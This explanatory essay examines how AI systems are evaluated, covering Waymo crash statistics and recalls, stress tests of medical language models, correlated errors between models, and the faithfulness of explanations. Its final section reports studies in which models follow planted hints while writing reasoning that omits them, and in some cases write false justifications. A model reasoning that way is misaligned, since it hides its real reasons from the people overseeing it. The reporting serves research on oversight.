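Waymo also responds to the worry that cheap taxis will add traffic, arguing that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased. Waymo understates its case here, because if a Waymo mile carries 18% of the risk of a human-driven mile, replacing one human-driven mile removes enough risk to offset more than four additional Waymo miles.

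*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that NHTSA collects the federal reports to monitor incidents, that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that raw counts rise with miles driven. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Dividing by mileage, as Waymo does, corrects for the miles driven but not for unverified reports.

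Some people think beating the average driver is not enough. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, told CBS News in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that driverless cars "need to be held to a higher standard". Waymo agrees that a lower crash rate does not by itself show that a car is safe enough, and says it decides that separately before each software release. It also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation in which releasing a slightly better-than-human system early prevented more harm than waiting years for a much better one.

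### Too few miles to count deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. The American death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and was 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). For 271.3 million miles, that gives

2.713 × 1.1 ≈ 3.0  and  2.713 × 1.4 ≈ 3.8

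so human drivers would be expected to have three or four deaths, or 3.6 at the 2022 rate. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison excludes, so the figure is only approximate.

A fleet as deadly as human drivers would average 3.6 deaths, and would have between one and seven about 94% of the time. A fleet half as deadly would have two or more deaths 54% of the time. We could therefore learn very little from two or three deaths about which kind of fleet we had.

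Waymo's record contains about three crashes in the serious-injury category, which includes deaths, so at most about three were fatal. If none were, that would be fairly good evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have no fatal crashes only 2.6% of the time. If all three were fatal, the record would be about what one would expect of human drivers. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time, and one or two such cases could matter when the total is about three.

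To make up for the shortage of miles driven, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused all of these crashes, the simulation could not reveal deaths that only a machine would cause.

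### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. She had minor injuries. Waymo says she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before touching her, as quoted in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). The company also says an attentive human driver would have hit her at a higher speed, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026).

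The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the school and the car, and describes a queue of cars instead of a double-parked SUV. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran between it and the SUV in front. A driver might not foresee a child behind a double-parked SUV, but should expect children to get out of cars queuing beside a school at drop-off. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the taxi showed appropriate caution, given the hour, the school and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver concerns how well the car reacted, while NHTSA is also examining how it was driving before the girl appeared.

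The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces that square by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop a car travelling at 15 mph. With the same braking from the same spot, the slower car would therefore have stopped before it reached the child. This calculation relies on Waymo's figure for the speed at impact and does not prove that 17 mph was careless, but it does show that a car can react better than a person and still hit a child whom a slower car would have missed. Waymo's statistics presumably count this collision among the seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected of human drivers.

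### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's taxis began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. The company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an NHTSA form that the manufacturer fills in.

Waymo's software already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The feature uses predictions of what other road users are about to do, and a release dated 20 August changed how the software makes them. After that change, a fault appeared in which a taxi correctly waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way.

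Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers noticed that the taxis were passing buses more often, found the cause in October, and installed a fix on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the police had issued 12 citations, but no taxi had hit anyone.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and in one, the taxi drove past while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours children travel to and from school. Waymo declined, as Wilkins (2025) reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the update had made the cars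 better than human drivers around school buses, and that they had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

The pedestrian figure does not measure the danger of illegally passing a school bus, because a crash rate reflects dangerous driving only after it has caused enough crashes. If one illegal pass in a thousand injured a child (an invented figure), Austin's 19 violations and the six that schools in Atlanta recorded would lead to an expected 0.025 injuries, too few to detect among 182 injury crashes. But each pass would carry as much risk as about 1,500 miles of the taxi's ordinary driving, within a few seconds.

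After the fix, the district reported five more violations in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from 12 January 2026 with a different cause. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus.

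Five human drivers passed the same bus illegally, so Peña may well be right that people do worse. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses, but the filing does not give the rates. In the January case, a human check introduced an error.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

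### Floodwater and a blackout

On 20 April 2026, an empty taxi reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected that the water might be impassable but slowed the car without stopping it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy, applied the same day, used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but did not make the software stop at such water. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

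Keeping the cars away from a hazard is a sensible precaution, but it also removes hard cases from the record. If the taxis don't run in bad weather, for example, their crash rate can improve without any change in how they drive.

Waymo's service failed during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 even though each car did roughly what its designers intended. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that these requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm. Cars waiting for a reply stood at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

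There were 829 Waymos in the affected area at some point that day. Suppose, for illustration, that each needed one minute of help an hour, at random times. About 14 workers could keep up on average. If each needed a minute of help every five minutes, it would take about 166. Human drivers also make mistakes when traffic lights are out, but they don't all depend on the same small staff for help. The cars' errors can be correlated because the cars share staff as well as software.

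Between noon and 11 pm, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Police or other emergency staff had to move two of the cars. Photographs also showed taxis blocking other taxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a system. Waymo has since added an alarm for surges in requests and a way to tell all the cars that an area has lost power.

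Crash rates may not capture any of this. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes a Waymo taxi that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, until a police officer got in and drove the taxi away. Crash statistics would leave out anyone harmed by the delay, because there was no collision. By then, the city had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos since July 2024.

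### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed its procedures and resumed. On 18 May seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

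One passenger, Elliot Slade, thought that he and his fiancée would die when their car sped through a construction zone with the police in pursuit. Waymo gave him three free rides, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, began updating them on 16 June, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June every car had the new software, which was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it detected one. Updating the whole fleet took two weeks, but any fault the update missed would remain in every car.

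On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it demonstrates that its corrections work. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had come after Waymo's earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every other market too, but its taxis kept running on city streets.

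Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the freeway closures, but the department acted because of the danger to construction workers. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, sometimes because they are drunk or confused, but nobody has published how often per mile they do so, so no one can say whether Waymo's cars do it more often. Even if Waymo's cars do it less often, several of them can make the mistake on the same day for the same reason, as they did in April, May and November.

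On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had no permanent remedy yet for the closed-lane problem, so it was keeping its taxis off freeways. The other recall followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the taxi stopped when an officer signalled, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the taxi moved into the path of another vehicle. Waymo installed a fix between mid-September and 6 November, so every taxi in the fleet could have made the same mistake for four months after the crash.

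## Stress tests: errors that people would not make

Waymo discovered that its cars would drive into closed freeway lanes after some had done so in traffic. Researchers use stress tests to look for such failures in advance. They change a case in a way that should not affect the right answer, or move the system to a place it was not built for, and check whether its output changes. If a small or odd change makes the system fail in a case that a competent person would handle, the failure is called a brittle error. Researchers usually choose cases they expect to cause trouble, so a system normally fails more often in a stress test than in ordinary use.

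### Shortcuts and altered images

A neural network learns whatever in its training examples predicts the label, including features unrelated to what the label means. Computer scientists call this shortcut learning. The ink marks around suspicious moles were one example.

The best-known study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could tell the two systems' X-rays apart almost perfectly. Ranking every X-ray from the first system above every X-ray from the second would have given an AUC of 0.86 without any information about the lungs. A network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems, but 0.82 on X-rays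 from the third system.

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays, often using images of infected patients from one source and healthy patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that such networks relied on differences between the sources and failed in new hospitals. The paper also warned that a good result at a new hospital does not rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too. For example, if hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a network that detects the patient's position will do well until a hospital changes that practice.

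These networks are now outdated, and researchers have become better at checking their data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one shortcut, such as image sharpness. If sharpness alone separates the infected patients from the others, the dataset is unsafe to train on. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers a free tool that screens large collections of X-rays and suggests which ones a person should look at.

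Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a system fail, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. They work because many tiny changes add up. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers, and an invisible change to any one of them moves the network's score by 0.0001. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.04. But if an attacker works out the harmful direction for each number and changes them all that way, the score moves by 15. Ordinary dust or blur will almost never have this effect, so adversarial examples are mainly a security problem. Researchers first described them in 2013 and have since made networks harder to fool by training them on altered images, though this usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered ones.

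### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, many without testing it on their own patients. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but when Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model independently in 2021, they got 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests.

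One likely reason is that the model counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. This resembles a shortcut, because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. An alarm that depends on that suspicion can look accurate in past records without giving the doctor new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each adjusted it, and this time confirmed Epic's figures.

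| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites, and the new one did better at every site. But the hospitals use very different alarm thresholds. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would miss far more than 40% of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have many more false alarms at 14. A hospital can therefore buy a model that ranks patients well and still make bad decisions with it by copying another hospital's threshold.

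Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises ignoring the model's scores for them. These were 30% of all sepsis patients at Michigan, so the model does not help with a large group of them. The study also did not test whether the alarms improved treatment. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model.

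### Reworded questions and irrelevant details

Medical exam questions are convenient for stress-testing language models because the right answer is known and a doctor can confirm that a change has not affected it. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which became the right option. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3's from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points. No doctors answered the altered questions, and people may also find it harder to reject every familiar option than to recognise the right one.

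*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) compared models with doctors on 100 questions written so that a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a possible brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Five doctors averaged 66%, while the best models, from late 2024 and early 2025, scored about 50%. When a question involved a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

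The questions were meant to defeat language models, so the 16-point gap does not measure how much better doctors are in general. The doctors also made different mistakes from the models. On the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong, the doctors answered correctly 36% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 51% of the time.

Even one irrelevant sentence can change a model's answer. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025), Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues inserted plausible patient remarks into exam questions. In one question, a man smells of alcohol, slurs his speech and has alcohol in his blood. After the team added that his aunt's friend carries candy because of low blood sugar, GPT-4o diagnosed low blood sugar. The remarks cut accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points. The average drop was about 4 points for commercial models and about 10 for open ones. OpenAI's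 o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the most robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on nine open models, which lost between 7 and 13 points. The team then wrote up to 24 irrelevant sentences of each type for every question and kept the one that most misled a separate model. With these sentences, the nine models lost between 19 and 32 points. Someone trying to cause errors could achieve the larger loss, while careless wording might cause a loss closer to the smaller one.

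Hong and colleagues also found a partial repair. They made each model ignore the sentence that most influenced its answer if that sentence fitted badly with the rest of the case. Accuracy on the misleading questions rose by 17 to 23 points, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 2 points because the method sometimes made the model ignore a real symptom. The three models they repaired are small, with about 8 billion adjustable settings, and much weaker than the leading commercial models.

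Patients' messages are closer to real use than exam questions. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) found that typos, extra white space, missing gender markers and dramatic language could change a model's treatment advice (reported by Zewe in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*). A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), asked ten doctors and five models whether patients could look after themselves, needed to see someone, or needed a test. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual doctors did (90.5%). When the team rewrote the messages in a more colourful tone, its score fell by 10 points.

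The rewriting might have changed the medical content, so the team repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same. The doctors' accuracy then changed by less than a point, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Llama 3.3 lost 3.5, and two smaller models lost 13 and 14. This comparison favours the doctors, because it removes the cases where rewording changed their advice but keeps those where it changed only the models' advice. The losses of 13 and 14 points are too large to be explained by this bias, but it may account for part of the smaller ones.

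Newer models still have some of this weakness. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. Rewording changed their judgements about which patient was more urgent only about 5% of the time. But when the testers added a contradiction to 40 cases, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in 5 cases where the other three kept theirs.

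Some models can also answer questions about images they have not received. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 medical questions that doctors agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66% right with the picture and 38% without it, while guessing would give 20%. It may have seen some of the questions in training, or learned which diagnoses tend to be the answer. Without the picture, GPT-4o mostly declined to answer, as a careful doctor would, so its accuracy was only 3%, the lowest in the test.

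In another 40 questions, the team swapped the picture for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. The team acknowledges that the new pictures may have been harder to interpret, but a fall of more than 30 points suggests that the models often gave the usual answer to the question instead of using the picture. *MedEinst* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT-5 with written cases, where it often chose the typical diagnosis after the evidence had changed.

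### Tasks that look alike

People who can do a task can usually do a slight variation of it. This is less predictable with language models, and models with the same score can differ greatly in how well they handle variations.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what 684 short programs would output. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99%. When tested on ten new inputs for each program, Gemini 3 Pro still scored about 99%, while GPT-5.2 dropped to about 80%. However, when a new input made a program crash, Gemini 3 Pro predicted the crash only about half the time.

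School mathematics shows a similar pattern. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, turned 100 problems into 4,473 altered versions and tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4 mini on them. The stronger models handled rephrasing, spelling mistakes and odd formatting well. They also usually noticed when a problem lacked a necessary number. But when a problem had an impossible premise, all four models tended to calculate an answer anyway. A teacher who saw a pupil spot the missing number would probably expect the pupil to notice the impossible premise as well.

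Longer conversations cause larger failures. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), testers inserted misleading messages into long scientific tasks. One kind of message cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 97% to 44% in one part of the test, but only from 99% to 92% in another. GPT-5.6 lost about 7 points in one part under a different kind of message. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so these figures may understate what the best models can do.

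### Different models, same mistakes

A hospital or court worried about one model's odd errors might ask a second model to check it. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

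Models from the same company made more of the same mistakes. Surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The team then simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. As with the pymetrics applicants, not all of the 20% were rejected because of a shared mistake.

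Later studies found the same thing in stronger models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Among six leading models, the average correlation between errors was 0.44. If *n* judges are equally accurate and any two have correlation *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges to which they are equivalent:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] = 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9

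A hospital that consulted all six would therefore get about as much independent evidence as from two. Using models from different companies did not help, because their errors were about as correlated (0.42) as those of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The errors of a leading model and a weaker open model had a correlation of only 0.07, but the weaker model also makes more mistakes.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a plausible wrong one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

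Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, which is more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A vote among the models cannot produce the right answer to those problems, because none of them has it. Some of the 17 may be due to faults in the answer key or the marking, as most of the apparent errors in the physics tests were. With only 17 problems, a few such faults would remove much of the difference.

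It isn't clear that people's errors are much less correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The comparison also depends on the type of question, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. To establish whether people's errors are less correlated, a test would have to give people and models the same questions.

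### Comparing machine mistakes with human ones

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, uses a measure called error consistency to test whether image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures as people. Two decision-makers who are both usually right agree most of the time whatever their methods, so the few cases that one of them gets wrong are the most informative.

Let *p*ₒ be the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong. Let *p*ₑ be the share one would expect if their errors were unrelated. Error consistency is

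*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*κ* is 0 when the errors overlap only by chance and 1 when both err on exactly the same cases. Suppose a doctor misreads 100 of 1,000 scans and a system misreads 50. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the scans and both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.86. The value of *κ* then depends on how many scans both misread.

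| Scans that both misread | *p*ₒ | *κ* | System errors on scans the doctor reads correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | −0.07 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 30 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0 |

The system makes half as many errors as the doctor in every row. In the first row, replacing the doctor would spare 100 patients a mistake but expose 50 others who are safe now to one. In the last row, it would harm no one who is safe now.

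*LAION-C* (2025) compared recent image-recognition models with people and reported *κ* values between 0.15 and 0.45, so the models' mistakes overlap with human ones by more than chance but are still quite different. Small differences within that range mean little. In the third row of the table, chance alone could easily produce 13 to 27 shared errors, putting *κ* between 0.11 and 0.31. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reached the same conclusion with real data. The gap between people and machines is probably real, but the measure is too noisy to show which of two models is more like a person.

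### What experts overlook

People also make errors that look absurd to others. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

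Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it is not limited to experiments with gorillas. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes experiments in which radiologists missed important unexpected findings, and notes that spotting one abnormality makes people less likely to notice another. In an experiment described in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, people looked at road photographs for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. About 10% did not notice a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing beside it.

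These experiments are stress tests of people, so they don't show how often experts miss something obvious in a clinic. The radiologists were also doing what the researchers had asked, and a program built to find nodules would probably not report a gorilla either. In a way, GPT-4o made the opposite mistake, because it used a remark about candy that it should have ignored, while the radiologists overlooked something outside their task.

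### Worse, or only harder to foresee

A missed tumour is equally bad whether a tired doctor overlooked it or an odd sentence in the notes misled a system. If the system makes fewer mistakes of equal seriousness, their strangeness alone is not a reason to prefer the doctor. Machine errors can be more serious, but there's no general reason they must be, and these stress tests mostly measure the number of errors, not the harm they cause.

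Foreseeability matters because supervisors have to decide which cases to check. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a senior doctor can recheck 100 of 1,000 cases and corrects every error among them. Junior doctors make 100 errors, 60 of them in the 100 cases that look hardest. Rechecking those cases leaves 40 errors. A system makes 50 errors, but they are spread evenly, so rechecking any 100 cases catches about 5 and leaves about 45. More errors therefore reach patients with the system, even though it makes half as many as the junior doctors.

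This result depends on the supervisor not knowing where the system fails. If stress tests show that it fails mostly on certain cases, such as messages in an emotional tone, the supervisor can recheck those instead. The system's confidence would be a simpler guide, but it is unreliable. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues put each question to the models 15 times and used agreement between the answers as the measure of confidence. The models were overconfident and often repeated the same wrong answer. A second model is also a limited check, because the best models share many errors.

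A doctor and a system whose errors overlap little could correct each other. In the example with 20 shared errors, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be wrong on 20 of the 1,000 scans. The trials of people working with AI suggest that reviewers seldom know which to believe, so a hospital should not expect an error count close to 20.

A hospital can, however, test a machine much more thoroughly than it can test its staff. It can run a system on 10,000 old cases, reword each one in ten ways, and repeat this after every software update. It can't ask a radiologist to read the same scan eleven times without remembering it. Many machine errors are therefore hard to foresee only because no one has run the right test, though someone first has to think of that test.

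## Tests of whether a system's reasons can be known

If people could read a system's reasons directly, they would not have to guess which test might make it fail. Hospital staff could have seen that the sepsis model relied on antibiotic orders, and an injured person could find out what went wrong. Whether this is possible depends on why the reasons are hidden and whether the explanations people get are true.

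### Why the reasons are hidden

In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as with COMPAS. New York City also assigns pupils to schools by priority rules and random numbers, and according to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), officials do not disclose the process to parents, citing trade secrets and the risk that parents would game it. The second is the reader's lack of expertise. A statistician can work out from a published regression how a score arose, but most defendants cannot. The third is complexity, as with neural networks.

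A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula, and a defendant can hire an expert to read it, but neither step helps with a neural network that no expert can follow. Engineers write programs that produce explanations of such a network's decisions after the fact, and someone then has to check those explanations.

### Checking an explanation against the system

For an image classifier, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered most. Researchers can test the map by changing the input. Blanking out the highlighted area should change the output more than blanking out an area of the same size elsewhere. They can also change the model, because its explanation should then change too.

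In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's settings with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, which destroyed what it had learned. Some saliency methods then produced very different maps, as they should. But two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, still produced nearly the same map after the team randomised the upper layers. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in any picture without using a classifier.

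The maps had seemed right because they showed a bird's outline, which is what a person would expect a bird detector to use. The test can reject a method, but it can't prove one correct, since a map that changes with the model may still describe the model badly. These methods are old, but researchers apply the same logic to the explanations that language models write.

### Written reasoning and planted cues

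Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text gives their actual reasons, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint at a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and it should appear in the written reasoning if that reasoning is faithful.

A model sometimes changes its answer by chance, and researchers can estimate how often. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 four-option questions correctly. When given hints, it switches to the hinted answer on 30 questions and to one of the two other wrong answers on 4. Chance therefore produces about 2 switches to each wrong answer, so the hint accounts for about 28 of the 30.

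In an example from *CRoS* (2026), seven models correctly gave 1 as the next number in a sequence, but all seven changed their answer to 0 when a hint pointed to 0. Most of them justified the new answer without mentioning the hint.

In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI models mention the hints they use to reach an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

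These percentages may understate how much the reasoning reveals, because a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava tested this in 2026 and found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined cases in which a small version of DeepSeek R1 had followed a cue without mentioning it, and tracked the probability of the planted answer through the reasoning. When the cue was misleading evidence, that probability typically reached one half about a third of the way through. When the cue was just an answer, it took until nearly three quarters of the way through. Some of that later rise may reflect an ordinary tendency to settle on an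 answer late, which the study could not check because it had no matching cases without a cue. A doctor who read the reasoning would still have a better chance of noticing the influence of bad evidence than that of an answer the model adopted near the end.

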